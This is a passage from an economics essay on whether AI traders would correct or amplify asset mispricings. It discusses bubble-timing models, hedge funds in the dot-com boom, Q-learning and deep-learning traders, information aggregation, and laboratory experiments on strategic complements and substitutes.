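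This rule also shows how large a bubble can become. Suppose the price grows 5% a month faster than money in the bank, and 12 months pass before enough arbitrageurs have noticed the bubble to burst it. If the price hasn't crashed when an arbitrageur is about to sell, the bubble can't have started more than 12 months before that arbitrageur noticed it. If all possible starting dates are equally likely, the crash is equally likely at any time in the next 12 months, so the chance that it comes in the next month is about one in 12. The arbitrageur should sell when one-twelfth of the potential loss equals 5%, which happens when the bubble makes up 60% of the price.

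At that point the price is 2.5 times fundamental value. If fundamental value grows at the bank's interest rate, the crash comes about 18 months after the bubble began, and each arbitrageur who sold had known about the bubble for roughly six months.

Economists used to rule out such bubbles by arguing that if a bubble must end by some date, everyone will want to sell just before then, which makes it end earlier, so everyone will want to sell earlier still, and so on until the bubble never starts. Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders reason the same way, but as the expected crash moves earlier, the bubble at that time is smaller and staying in is less risky. The expected crash therefore stops moving earlier before the bubble has been eliminated.

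News matters in this model even when it contains little information about value, because it gives arbitrageurs a common moment to sell. A moderate price drop can do the same and turn into a crash.

One weakness of the model is that the price doesn't respond to selling until the crash, so arbitrageurs can't tell from it whether others have begun to leave. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge this and expect their main results to hold in a market with noisy prices. Antonio Doblas-Madrid published a version in 2012 in which all traders are rational and prices balance supply and demand, and *Finite Bubbles, Infinite Bubbles, and Crypto Assets* (Araujo and Doblas-Madrid, 2026) extends it. Noise matters because if the price moved smoothly with arbitrageurs' selling, everyone could work out when the bubble began, and the uncertainty that sustains it would disappear. AI traders that are good at detecting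 other traders' sales in noisy data would therefore tend to shorten bubbles.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Abreu and Brunnermeier illustrate their argument with two hedge funds from the boom in internet shares, which peaked in early 2000. Julian Robertson, who ran the Tiger fund, thought technology shares were overvalued and refused to buy them. Tiger's returns fell behind those of funds that owned them, and it closed. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, also thought they were overvalued but held them anyway. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses, saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," meaning that the boom had ended sooner than the fund expected.

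Both managers were right about value and still failed, but two famous failures are little evidence of how hedge funds behaved in general. In lecture slides on the model, Brunnermeier cites his 2004 study with Stefan Nagel of what hedge funds owned during the boom. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that the funds were heavily invested in technology shares and did not act as a correcting force. Their exposure relative to the market as a whole was greatest in September 1999, about six months before the peak. They also tended to reduce their holdings of individual companies before the share prices collapsed, so they gained from the rise and avoided much of the fall.

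The timing of these sales makes it hard to argue that the funds simply shared the public's enthusiasm. But the evidence covers only one bubble, and it comes from quarterly reports in which large American investment managers list the shares they own but not their short positions, so a fund could have owned some technology shares while betting against others. Still, hedge funds were among the most capable traders of the time, and Fama's argument predicts that they should have sold.

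### Which obstacles AI could remove

Several of these obstacles come from what traders don't know or don't notice, and AI could reduce them. Others come from money and contracts.

AI could help most clearly by noticing bubbles sooner. In the example above, the bubble grew to 60% of the price because it took 12 months for enough arbitrageurs to notice it. If software shortened this to one month, arbitrageurs following the same rule would sell when the bubble made up about 5% of the price, less than a day after each noticed it. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that the bubble disappears completely as the differences in timing go to zero. But these differences also represent disagreements about value, which faster reading won't necessarily settle. Well-informed analysts can disagree for years about the value of a company with a new technology, because it depends on profits decades away.

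The cost of analysis matters because arbitrageurs specialise. Shleifer and Vishny argue that when the specialists in one market have to sell, outsiders usually don't replace them because they lack the experience. An AI system could let a fund learn about an unfamiliar market in days. But the fund would still need to build a reputation in that market before outside investors trusted it with money for such trades, which takes longer.

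Greater speed helps when the price gap is simple and closes quickly. Shleifer and Vishny describe two equivalent contracts on German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt makes 5,000 marks when the prices meet. Faster programs would close the gap sooner and leave less time for anything to go wrong.

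Even this trade requires the arbitrageur to deposit 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before the two prices converge, the exchange there immediately demands another 5,000. Skill may increase a trader's capital over time, but a skilled trader who can't pay that day still has to close the position at a loss.

Borrowing makes this worse, and lenders apply the same rules to people and programs. The fund in the earlier example had to sell at 60 because of its debt, and a more accurate estimate of the asset's value would not have changed that. Greater skill might even increase the danger if it persuades lenders to lend more.

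Short-sale costs limit how far anyone can correct an overpriced share. Suppose a share worth 60 trades at 80 and the owner who lends it charges 10% of its price, or 8, per year. The short seller stands to gain 20, which covers two and a half years of fees. If the correction is likely to take longer, even a trader who is certain the share is overpriced should not short it. AI could help predict when the price will fall, but it cannot change the lender's fee.

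AI could help impatient investors understand how a fund trades, so that they panic less after a loss. But managers who want to keep a profitable strategy secret won't explain it, and a strategy that a neural network has learned may be hard to explain at all. Shleifer and Vishny expect investors to react most strongly to losses at new funds with short records, as most AI-run funds would be. They also assume that arbitrageurs in the same specialised market hold the same positions and so lose their investors together. Funds that rely on similar AI models could easily do the same.

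If this is right, AI should remove many small mispricings that disappear quickly once somebody notices them. Large mispricings that take years to correct would be more likely to remain, because the main difficulty is funding a position for that long.

### How many trend followers it takes

Those who expect capable traders to correct prices can rightly point out that the feedback model's overshoot depends on how strong feedback trading is and falls quickly when feedback traders are scarce. The table uses Arnold and Brunner's formula for an asset with an expected payoff of 60 and news worth 10, so the correct price is 70.

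| Feedback demand relative to value-based demand | Price after the news | Overpricing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 71.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 73.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 110.0 | 40.0 |

At 10%, the overshoot is small enough that few people would notice. At 80%, the price rises by five times the value of the news. At 100%, the model breaks down because no price is high enough to balance supply and demand.

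Abreu and Brunnermeier's bubble also requires buyers who are less sophisticated. If these enthusiasts have half as much money to absorb the arbitrageurs' sales, the arbitrageurs who notice the bubble over six months, rather than 12, are enough to burst it, and the bubble reaches 30% of the price instead of 60%.

Arnold and Brunner also show that the result depends on timing. Capable speculators prevent the mispricing if there is one more day of trading before the payoff and feedback traders respond only to the latest price change. Without speculators, the price rises from 60 to 70 when the news becomes public, and feedback traders respond by buying, which raises the price to 75 on the last day of trading. With speculators, the price goes to 70 at once and stays there. When feedback traders buy on the second day, speculators can safely sell short to them at 70, because they know that this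 demand will be gone by the third day and they can buy back at the same price.

The size of the overshoot depends on how strongly feedback traders still react, on the last day of trading, to the price rise that occurred when speculators got the news. If that reaction fades with time, the overshoot is smaller when speculators get the news earlier. AI traders that discover information sooner might therefore do less harm than slower speculators, even when both expect feedback traders to follow them.

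Speculators may also be less to blame for overpricing than the basic model suggests, because they may only speed up a rise that feedback traders would cause anyway. If feedback traders respond to the whole past rise and there are many days of trading, the price without speculators goes to 70, then 75, then 77.5, and gradually approaches 80. With speculators, it reaches 80 immediately.

This reply is more reassuring if feedback traders become scarce. They might, since they lose money on average and some may begin to take advice from software that tells them not to chase rising prices. But a long boom attracts new investors who have seen only rising prices. Programs can be feedback traders too, as the copies of Qwen3-14B were in Saxena and colleagues' experiment. If cheap AI traders like these multiply along with the capable ones, the capable ones will have more trends to exploit.

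## The case that AI traders gain only a limited advantage

Both cases so far depend on capable traders knowing more than market prices reflect and continuing to profit from it. Continuing to profit is hard because trading on information moves the price, which lets everyone else infer part of what the trader knows.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* argues that if information costs money, prices have to stay wrong by enough to cover the research costs of the traders who correct them. Suppose research shows that a share trading at 60 is worth 80. If prices always revealed everything traders know, the price would rise to 80 as soon as the researcher tried to buy. Everyone else could learn the share's value from its price, and the researcher would earn nothing from the research. Nobody would then pay for research, and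 prices would have nothing to reveal.

In the usual version of the argument, noise traders make this possible, because their random orders hide some of the informed buying. Suppose noise traders lose 1,000 a day to informed traders, who share it equally, and research costs each informed trader 10 a day. If 50 people do research, each earns 20, so others join until there are 100 and research no longer pays. If AI cuts the cost of research to 1, up to 1,000 people can do it. Prices become more informative, but each informed trader still earns only enough to cover the research. (Noise traders would probably lose less as prices improved, so the number would stop short of 1,000.)

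Informed traders may keep some advantage even if noise traders disappear. The classic model assumes that investors take the same gambles whether they are rich or poor. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) instead assumes that richer investors take bigger gambles. The price then combines traders' information imperfectly, and private information always has some value.

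### AI traders that learn only from prices

Dou and colleagues ask when an AI trader could beat people in a market for a single asset whose value changes from period to period. Each person receives a private signal equal to the true value plus a random error. Cursed people use only their signal, while level-k thinkers also use the price. The AI traders see only prices and learn by Q-learning.

Each AI trader scores trading rules, which state how much to buy or sell at every possible price, and adjusts the scores in smaller steps as it gains experience. The traders start with different rules and settings, but they all trade at the same prices, so a rule that earns well for one earns well for all, and eventually they rank the rules in the same way. Dou and colleagues prove that on average they converge on the rule that a perfectly rational investor without private information would use. They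 call this algorithmic herding.

We can work out this rule for a simple market in which everyone is cursed apart from a few AI traders. The asset is worth 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in people's signals have the same standard deviation, so someone whose signal is 80 sensibly estimates 70. If the asset really is worth 80, people's errors cancel out, their average estimate is 70, and the price is about 70. The price therefore moves only half as far from 60 as the value does. Noise traders also move the price at random, with a standard deviation of 4. Taking both effects into account, the best estimate of value at a price of 70 is about 72.2. An AI trader therefore learns to buy when the price is above 60 and sell when it is below, without knowing why this works.

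A fully rational person can draw the same conclusion from the price and also has a signal. If the signal is 90, the best estimate rises from 72.2 to about 77.2. Dou and colleagues prove that this extra information always lets the most sophisticated people earn more than the AI traders. Their signals don't have to be more accurate than the price, as long as they contain information the price does not.

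Dou and colleagues assume that trading costs rise with the square of a trader's position. If holding x units costs x² / 2, a fully rational person in the simple market earns about 6.5 per period after costs, an AI trader earns about 1, and a cursed person loses about 4.5.

The AI traders' performance also depends on the people they learn from. In a further calculation by Dou and colleagues, AI traders that learned in a market of shallow thinkers and then traded among fully rational people did worse than those that had learned among deeper thinkers. Buying whenever the price is above 60 works among cursed people because they react too little to news. Among rational people the price has already moved further, so the same rule leads the AI trader to buy too much.

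### When AI traders beat the least sophisticated people

A cursed person in the simple market whose signal is 70 estimates a value of 65, so at a price of 70 they sell. Someone who also learned from the price would estimate about 71.6 and buy. The cursed person mistakenly trades heavily on the errors in their own signal. Before costs they make about 16 per period, mostly at the expense of noise traders, while the AI trader makes about 2. After costs the AI trader does better here, mainly because it trades less. Its small positions cost about 1, while the cursed person's large ones cost about 20.5.

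The AI trader out-earns a cursed person whenever the price is a better guide to value than that person's signal. This condition can fail in three ways. If people's signals are very precise, the price is a worse guide than the signals. If the signals are very poor, people hardly trade on them, so the AI trader can learn little from the price. And if noise trading is heavy, nobody can learn much from the price. The table shows when the AI trader earns more in the simple market, with all figures in standard deviations.

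| Price movement caused by noise traders | Signal errors for which the AI trader earns more |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 to 30 |
| 4 | 5 to 20 |
| 4.8 | 7.5 to 13.3 |
| 5 or more | None |

The AI traders' window, which Dou and colleagues describe as narrow, is narrow when noise trading is near the limit but covers most plausible signals when noise trading is light. How well AI traders do against ordinary investors therefore depends largely on the amount of noise trading, which is hard to measure in real markets.

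### Crowding

AI traders in this model also reduce each other's profits. When there are few of them, the price in the example is 70 and their best estimate is 72.2. If there are as many AI traders as people, their buying raises the price to about 71.1. This halves the gap they profit from, and each also buys half as much, so each earns a quarter of what it did before. With nine AI traders for every person, each earns one-hundredth of the original amount. Dou and colleagues prove that the profit per AI trader goes to zero as their number grows. In the simple market, even their combined profit shrinks once they outnumber the people.

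This crowding does little to make prices more accurate. The standard deviation of the gap between price and value is 6.4 without the AI traders and never falls below about 6.2, however many there are. They correct people's tendency to react too little but add no information of their own, so an observer can learn exactly as much from the price as before.

The proof of herding assumes that AI traders' own trades only weakly affect the profits they learn from. That condition is probably hardest to meet when AI traders make up most of the market, which is also when crowding matters most.

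Crowding can also shorten the life of a profitable pattern. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng and Chen (2026) model how long a pattern takes to lose half its profit. They divide 0.69 by the sum of the monthly rate at which the pattern would fade anyway and the monthly rate at which AI trading erodes it. The natural rate alone, 0.012, gives a half-life of about 58 months. Assuming that 70% of institutions use AI and that the AI systems' predictions have a correlation of about 0.6 reduces it to 18 months. In the model, AI would not shorten the half-life if the predictions were uncorrelated. The 18-month figure follows from these assumptions, since Meng and Chen test their model on simulations fitted to real data. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) cites more direct evidence from a study in which GPT-4's ability to predict share returns from news declined as the use of language models spread.

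Language models may herd less than Q-learners do. Kazinnik (2026) studied AI investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. The Q-learners coordinated well, although they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models held differing beliefs and coordinated less, which in a market would leave more room for each to profit. But Aldridge points out that agents running the same model may share its errors, and many funds could end up buying models from the same few AI companies.

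### What if the AI has private information?

The result that the best people always beat AI depends heavily on the assumption that only people have private information. A trader who correctly uses both the price and a private signal can't do worse than one who sees only the price. If an AI trader in the simple market received a signal as accurate as people's and learned to use it perfectly, it would earn 6.5 per period, the same as the best person. If its signal's errors were half as large, it would earn about 12.9, twice as much.

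Dou and colleagues made this assumption to isolate what a program can learn from prices. In the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Lewis (2026), *Equity Prediction Markets*, people have "superior private information". Cao, Jiang and colleagues, in *From Man vs Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that forecast share prices better than most human analysts. Its lead was larger for complex companies with a great deal of public information. People remained competitive when the important information required knowledge of an industry or company, such as what its intangible assets were. These results support the assumption for some shares but not all.

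AI traders could also collect private information themselves, for example by phoning a company's suppliers or counting the cars outside its shops in satellite photographs. But such information is private only while few traders have it, and Meng and Chen already list satellite images among the data that AI funds have in common.

People may also make poor use of the information they have. The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket* describes an experiment in which 118 volunteers, most of them graduate finance students, each received $50 to bet on American shares and government bonds. They saw the next day's news before betting but still found it hard to make money. Leading AI models also struggled in an updated version of the experiment. Dou and colleagues' most sophisticated people would not have made such mistakes, so real people's advantage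 is probably smaller.

AI agents with private signals can also struggle to learn from prices. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents that each knew part of the truth traded in a prediction market. They learned from prices in simple cases but did worse when this required more than two levels of reasoning about one another. However, the informed AI speculators that Dou and colleagues simulated earned high profits.

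A program can also earn money without an information advantage. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) put a Q-learner among rational investors who trade largely to share risk, as a farmer does by selling a crop in advance at a fixed price. The Q-learner can profit by taking the other side of these trades. It makes prices more volatile, but the average investor can still be better off.

### Better analysis can reveal fewer new facts

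Much of AI's benefit to traders comes from better analysis of information that everyone can already get. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market in which all investors see the same public record and each also has a private clue. One investor might visit a supplier and learn that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in published reports. Both can profit, but only the supplier visit adds a fact that the public record lacks.

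In Shimao's model, the amount an investor trades on a clue is the clue's weight in the investor's forecast, divided by the product of the investor's caution and the remaining uncertainty. Suppose public analysis leaves a variance of 100 in the estimate of a company's condition, the clue has an error variance of 100, and luck adds 100 to the variance of the payoff. The clue then gets a weight of 1/2, and the remaining variance of the payoff is 150. If better AI reduces the variance left by public analysis from 100 to 50, the clue's weight falls to 1/3 and the remaining variance to about 133. The lower risk encourages larger positions, but the drop in weight matters more, so the investor trades 25% less on the clue.

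Shimao proves that this happens when AI is first deployed if the private clues are about the same thing that determines the payoff. If the payoff also depends on something else, better public analysis might make investors trade more on their clues, but Shimao's simulations of such markets showed the same decline.

When everyone trades less on private clues and noise trading stays the same, the price reveals less about new facts. In one of Shimao's numerical examples, the precision of the price as a signal of those facts falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives. It falls again to 2.07 after investors retrain their models on the changed prices, a total decline of 16%.

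But the price also reflects the AI's analysis of public data, which helps people who can't do this analysis themselves. In another numerical market, as advanced AI spreads, the price contains about 13% less information beyond what advanced analysis of public data could find, but an observer with limited computing power learns about 36% more from it. A small investor might therefore find prices more helpful than before, while a lender that already uses advanced AI and wants to discover new problems at a company finds them less helpful.

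Shimao also tested this with neural networks that learned from market data. In each market, 55% of investors used a network to summarise the last 16 public observations, and the rest traded only on their clues and the price. Shimao compared markets where none, half or all of the 55% used a large network instead of a small one. Separate observers, too small to affect the price, forecast the next dividend with and without seeing the current price.

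When nobody had upgraded, seeing the price reduced the small network's average squared error from 0.349 to 0.301, which was lower than the large network's error of 0.315 without the price. When all of the 55% had upgraded, the benefit of seeing the price was 12.4% larger for the small network and 6.8% smaller for the large one.

Shimao then measured what an investor would gain by switching from the small network to the large one, before paying for the extra computing. This benefit was 44% smaller when all of the 55% had already upgraded than when none had. An investor can infer some of what others have worked out from the price, so repeating their analysis is worth less. This resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, except that the information is public and investors pay to analyse it.

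When all of the 55% upgraded, the price immediately became about 6.8% less precise about new facts. Its precision fell another 3% when only the other 45% retrained, because these investors learned from prices that other people's AI had changed. The neural markets started from only three independent training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but all three showed the same pattern in the value of prices and upgrades.

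### Earnings forecasts and language-model tests

Outside simulated markets, Shimao used models to predict American companies' quarterly earnings relative to analysts' forecasts, and tested them on 58,807 observations not used in training. Adding the share price, the company's market value and its latest monthly return reduced the average squared error by 0.60% for a simple model and by 0.14% for a richer one. Market prices therefore helped the weaker model more, as the theory predicts. But both gains are small, and the comparison does not show whether the spread of AI has changed prices.

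Shimao also gave two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same anonymous financial data on 50 cases, along with a hypothetical private estimate of the next earnings surprise. Shimao changed only this estimate to measure how strongly each model reacted to it. The newer model reacted about 6% less when it also had the company's past share returns, and the difference between the models was nearly twice as large with the returns as without them.

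This is weaker evidence. Both models reacted more to the private estimate when they had the past returns, though one would expect extra public data to make them rely less on the estimate. The newer model may also give less weight to any estimate with no source. The experiment measured only forecasts, so it can't show how much either model would have traded.

Shimao holds the accuracy of private clues fixed, which leaves out Grossman and Stiglitz's question of whether investors will pay to collect information. If trading on a clue becomes less profitable, fewer investors will pay to visit suppliers, and prices would reveal even less new information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites a 2018 study by Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can reduce how much information investors collect. On the other hand, AI could make private facts cheaper to find. Which effect is larger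 will probably vary between markets.

### Traders that have to learn by trial and error

Better software would not remove the limits that Dou et al. and Shimao describe, because the AI traders in Dou et al. already use the price as well as anyone could, and Shimao's effects grow stronger as AI improves. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) study the difficulty of learning to trade at all, a limit that better software might remove.

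Gufler and colleagues simulated markets for ten American shares, including IBM and Coca-Cola, using data on investors' holdings from 1982 to 2021. One, two or five AI traders decide what proportion of their money to put into a share, and their orders move its price. The traders start with no knowledge of how the market works. They use deep reinforcement learning, in which one neural network chooses how much to invest and another estimates how profitable that choice will be.

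Gufler and colleagues compare the AI traders with a benchmark of rational traders who see the same public information and know exactly how prices form. No one could do better than this benchmark, so AI traders that fall short of it would not necessarily lose to people. The table gives average returns per period.

| Number of traders | Combined wealth, as a share of the company's market value | Rational traders | AI traders |
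|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | About 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

Even perfectly rational traders earn less when they have more money to invest, because their own orders use up the opportunities. But the AI traders fall further behind the rational ones as their wealth grows, and five AI traders with a combined 10% of the wealth lose money. A simulation with a single small AI trader, which is close to how most people test a trading strategy on past prices, would not have shown these effects.

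Gufler and colleagues emphasize what they call a learning externality. AI traders try out random positions while they learn, which adds noise to the prices that the others are learning from. With five traders and 10% of the market value, this noise accounts for about 1.0 percentage point of the 3.0-point shortfall. Another 2.9 points come from the difficulty of learning the best response to the other AI traders, even after those traders have stopped experimenting. AI opponents also leave more opportunities than rational ones would, which reduces the shortfall by about 0.9 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from ordinary difficulty in learning, and a more capable program might close it.

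The AI traders still made prices more efficient. Without them, public information could predict about 13.3% of the variation in price changes. Five AI traders with 10% of the market value reduced this to about 7.6%, and rational traders would have reduced it to about 4.5%.

The AI traders were much worse than rational traders at steadying the market. When the supply of a share rose for one period and then returned to normal, five rational traders with 10% of the market value reduced the price fall by about 15%. Five AI traders made it very slightly larger. They treated the lower price as a sign that other investors wanted the share less, and they had learned that such drops in demand reverse only partly. The rational traders had an unfair advantage because they knew that the extra supply was temporary. But real AI traders also meet events that are missing from their training data, and anyone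 who has to sell at such a moment would get a worse price.

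## When it pays to trade with less sophisticated traders and when against them

The rational traders in Gufler and colleagues' simulation steadied share prices because buying when others sold was profitable. The speculators in the feedback-trading model understood value just as well, but they bought ahead of the crowd and pushed the price too high. To choose between these strategies, a trader needs to know how other people's mistakes change the profit from buying or selling, as well as what the asset is worth.

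Fehr and Tyran explain in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005) that one person's buying gives another a reason to buy too under strategic complements, and a reason to sell under strategic substitutes.

*Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) model economies that mix people who forecast well with people who forecast naively. The capable people take the naive ones' mistakes into account. When actions are strategic substitutes, the capable people do the opposite of what the naive ones do, so a few capable people can offset many errors. When actions are strategic complements, the capable people partly copy the errors, and the naive people affect the result more than their numbers would suggest.

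### Two markets with six forecasters

The laboratory market with a dividend of 3 is an example of complements. The price is the average of six forecasts plus 3, all divided by 1.05, and the fundamental value is 60. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the participants forecast the current price, which their forecasts determine, instead of the next period's price, and earn more the more accurate they are.

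Suppose five of six forecasters predict 100. If the sixth knows the asset is worth 60 and predicts 60, the price is about 91.7 and the sixth forecast misses by almost 32. The sixth forecaster's most accurate prediction is about 97.7, because the price is then also about 97.7. If the sixth also predicted 100, the price would be 98.1. So a forecaster who knows the true value and wants to earn as much as possible predicts 97.7, which reduces a mispricing of 38 by less than half a point.

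Now suppose the price is 120 minus the average forecast. Crop markets can work like this, because farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the bigger harvest lowers the price. The value is again 60, the only forecast that comes true if everybody makes it. If five participants forecast 70, the price is 50 when the sixth also forecasts 70 and 51.7 when the sixth forecasts 60. The sixth's most accurate forecast is about 52.9, which makes the price about 52.9 as well. This selfish forecast moves the price closer to 60 than a forecast of 60 does.

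The table shows what happens as accurate forecasters replace naive ones.

| Accurate forecasters out of six | Complements: price if the rest forecast 100 | Mispricing left | Substitutes: price if the rest forecast 70 | Mispricing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1 | 100% | 50.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 97.7 | 99% | 52.9 | 71% |
| 3 | 96.4 | 95% | 56.7 | 33% |
| 5 | 90.8 | 81% | 59.1 | 9% |
| 6 | 60.0 | 0% | 60.0 | 0% |

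With complements, a single naive forecaster among five accurate ones keeps the price at 90.8, almost 31 above value. The five could bring it down to about 66 by all forecasting 60. But each would then earn more by raising their own forecast to about 67.5. Once they had all done that, each would earn more by raising it again, and so on until the price was back at 90.8.

In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) had people forecast prices in two kinds of market, one where higher forecasts raise the price and one where they lower it. According to an early version from 2004, 78 participants took part in 13 markets of six forecasters each and earned money for accuracy. Kirchkamp's *Discussion of "Price Stability and Volatility in Markets"* gives the pricing rules. The price is 20/21 × (average forecast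 + 3) in the first kind of market and 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) in the second. Both have an equilibrium price of 60, and the price responds equally strongly to forecasts in each. Prices in the second kind quickly settled at 60, while large swings and long departures from 60 were likely in the first.

### How people adjust to an announced change

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the same contrast with 76 students in Zurich. The students played firms in groups of four and chose a price between 1 and 30 in each of 30 periods. Earnings depended on the student's own price and the average price of the other three. In ten groups it paid to charge more when the others charged more, and in nine it paid to charge less. The equilibrium, the earnings at equilibrium and the penalty for misjudging the others were the same in all the groups.

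After 15 periods the experimenters halved the amount of money in the economy by handing out new earnings tables. This lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. Everyone knew about the change and had time to study the tables, so fully rational players would have moved to the new price at once.

The substitutes groups adjusted almost immediately. Their average price was 1.17 below the new equilibrium in the next period, and it never differed from it by a statistically significant amount. Prices in the complements groups were 6.6 too high in the next period, stayed significantly too high for eight periods, and took about 12 periods to adjust fully.

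The students also had to state what they expected the others to charge. In both kinds of group, they chose prices close to the best reply to these expectations. But just after the change, students in the complements groups expected an average price 8.0 above the equilibrium, compared with 0.9 in the substitutes groups.

Confusion about money explains part of the delay. The tables gave earnings in money, so the figures were lower when prices were lower, even if real earnings (what the money could buy) were the same. When Fehr and Tyran gave other groups tables of real earnings, the complements groups still took four periods to adjust.

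Fehr and Tyran then simulated the game with three players who expect last period's price to continue and one who predicts the other three correctly. With substitutes, the price reached equilibrium in the third period after the change. With complements, this took 11 periods, only one fewer than if nobody had predicted correctly.

This would explain the gap if students in both conditions had reasoned equally well, but about 49% of those in the substitutes groups formed rational expectations after the change, compared with 26% in the complements groups. Fehr and Tyran attribute this difference to how much the mistakes cost. When three of the four players expect the old price to continue, one of those three misjudges the others' average price by only 2 with complements, but by 17 with substitutes. The forecasting example works the same way. With one accurate forecaster in the market, people who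 forecast 100 miss the price by just over 2 although they are wrong about value by 40, while people who forecast 70 in the crop market miss by 17. So less sophisticated traders may learn slowly in a bubble because their forecasts look good while it lasts.

About a quarter of the students in the complements groups went straight to the new equilibrium. They knew where the price should be but misjudged what the others would do, and afterwards they too expected prices to change slowly. Gemini-3-Flash made the same switch when it stopped forecasting 60 among trend-following models.

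These students set the prices of goods, and nobody could buy an underpriced asset or run out of money. Fehr and Tyran also designed the game so that groups could not gain by jointly keeping prices high. In early trials where groups could gain this way, students tried hard to keep prices high, which slowed the adjustment.

### How soon a trader has to sell

An asset market can involve complements or substitutes, depending on where a trader's profit will come from. Suppose enthusiastic buyers have pushed a share worth 60 up to 80. A trader who would keep it for its dividends loses 20 by buying, so the buyers' enthusiasm is a reason to sell. But a trader who expects to resell it to them for 85 next month gains 5 by buying. In the feedback-trading model, the speculators face complements on day 1, when they buy ahead of the feedback traders, and substitutes on day 2, when they sell to them.

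Traders have less reason to go along with others' forecasts when an asset pays off soon. In the laboratory market, almost all of the asset's value comes from its resale price. Suppose there is also a 50% chance each period that the issuer buys the asset back for 60. The fundamental value is still 60, but forecasts now have about half as much influence on the price. If five forecasters predict the price correctly and one forecasts 100, the price is about 65 instead of 91. Capable traders should therefore correct the price of a bond that repays next year more readily than that of a company whose profits are decades away.

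Impatient investors have the opposite effect, because a fund that may lose its clients after one bad quarter cares mostly about next quarter's price.

### Investors who buy what they think is overpriced

Surveys suggest that many investors think they can profit by moving with the crowd in the stock market. *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs* (Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan, 2024) studies more than 20 years of Robert Shiller's surveys of individual and institutional investors in the United States. Respondents say whether they think the market is overvalued, whether they think other investors are too optimistic, and what returns they expect over several periods.

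Most respondents thought that other investors were mistaken. When they considered others too optimistic, they expected higher returns than usual over the next one to three months, followed by a reversal, and recommended holding shares they believed were overpriced. These beliefs tended to follow good economic news. The respondents' short-term forecasts also explained much of how professional asset managers were invested, so the answers reflected actual investment behaviour.

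On average, following these forecasts lost money. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan calculated the results of buying or selling the market each month in proportion to the average forecast for the coming month. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by how much the return varies, was −0.29. The respondents thought they could profit by going along with other people's mistakes, but a trader who did the reverse of what the respondents' forecasts implied every month would have had a ratio of +0.29 before costs.

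To explain this, Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan built a model in which investors are right about value on average but wrong about one another. Suppose good news raises a share's value from 60 to 70, and a speculator expects overexcited investors to take the price to 80. It rises only to 75. The speculator concludes that the others have not yet absorbed all the news and buys, expecting the rest of the rise to follow. In reality, rational arbitrageurs are holding the price down, and speculators like this one are keeping it above 70.

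The model then adds level-k reasoning, so speculators at every level think they are one step ahead of the market. The overreaction shrinks as the level rises, and with unlimited reasoning the price is correct.

This supports the view that more capable traders will correct prices, but only if the speculators are wrong about the crowd. If many traders do keep buying after a rise, as in the feedback-trading model, a trader who reasons more deeply will still buy before them. The hedge funds that profited from the technology bubble appear to have predicted the crowd better than Shiller's respondents did. Some investors can predict what others will do, but the average investor who tries does badly.

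Zhou (2022), in *Informed speculation with k-level reasoning*, uses levels of reasoning to explain why some speculators follow price trends and others bet against them. In this model, a level-k speculator goes through k rounds of reasoning to work out what a price reveals. In a simple case, an investor who believes that nobody else learns from prices will take a rise as a sign of good news that the market has only partly absorbed, and buy. An investor who believes that most others think this way will suspect that they have pushed the price too far, and sell. Zhou examines how the mix of levels affects the market and finds that this kind of reasoning can account for overreaction, excessive price swings and excessive trading.

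### The bubble game

Survey answers can't show how many steps ahead an investor is thinking, but the experiment in *The Bubble Game* (Moinas and Pouget, 2012) varies the number of steps directly. Three traders receive offers to buy an asset that everybody knows is worthless. The first price is 1 with a probability of 1/2, 10 with a probability of 1/4, 100 with a probability of 1/8 and so on, and each later trader faces a price ten times the previous one. Each trader has €1, and a financier supplies the rest. A trader who buys and resells the asset ends up with €10, one who buys and can't resell it gets nothing, and one who refuses to buy keeps the €1.

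The traders don't know whether they are first, second or third, but they can infer something from the price. Someone who sees a price of 1 or 10 can't be third. At higher prices, the chance of being third is 4/7 unless the experimenters have capped the first price.

With a limit of 1, the three prices are always 1, 10 and 100. The trader who sees 100 knows there is nobody to sell to and should refuse to buy. The trader who sees 10 should foresee this and refuse too, and so should the trader who sees 1. With a limit of 10,000, reaching the same conclusion can take six steps. Without a limit, no trader is certain to be last, so buying can be rational for a trader who expects the others to buy.

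Moinas and Pouget had each of 234 business students in Toulouse play the game once. Three of the 29 students who knew they were last still bought the asset. Among students who saw a price of 1 or 10, 77% bought when prices were capped, and all bought when they were not. Students were also more likely to buy the further the price they saw was below the highest possible price.

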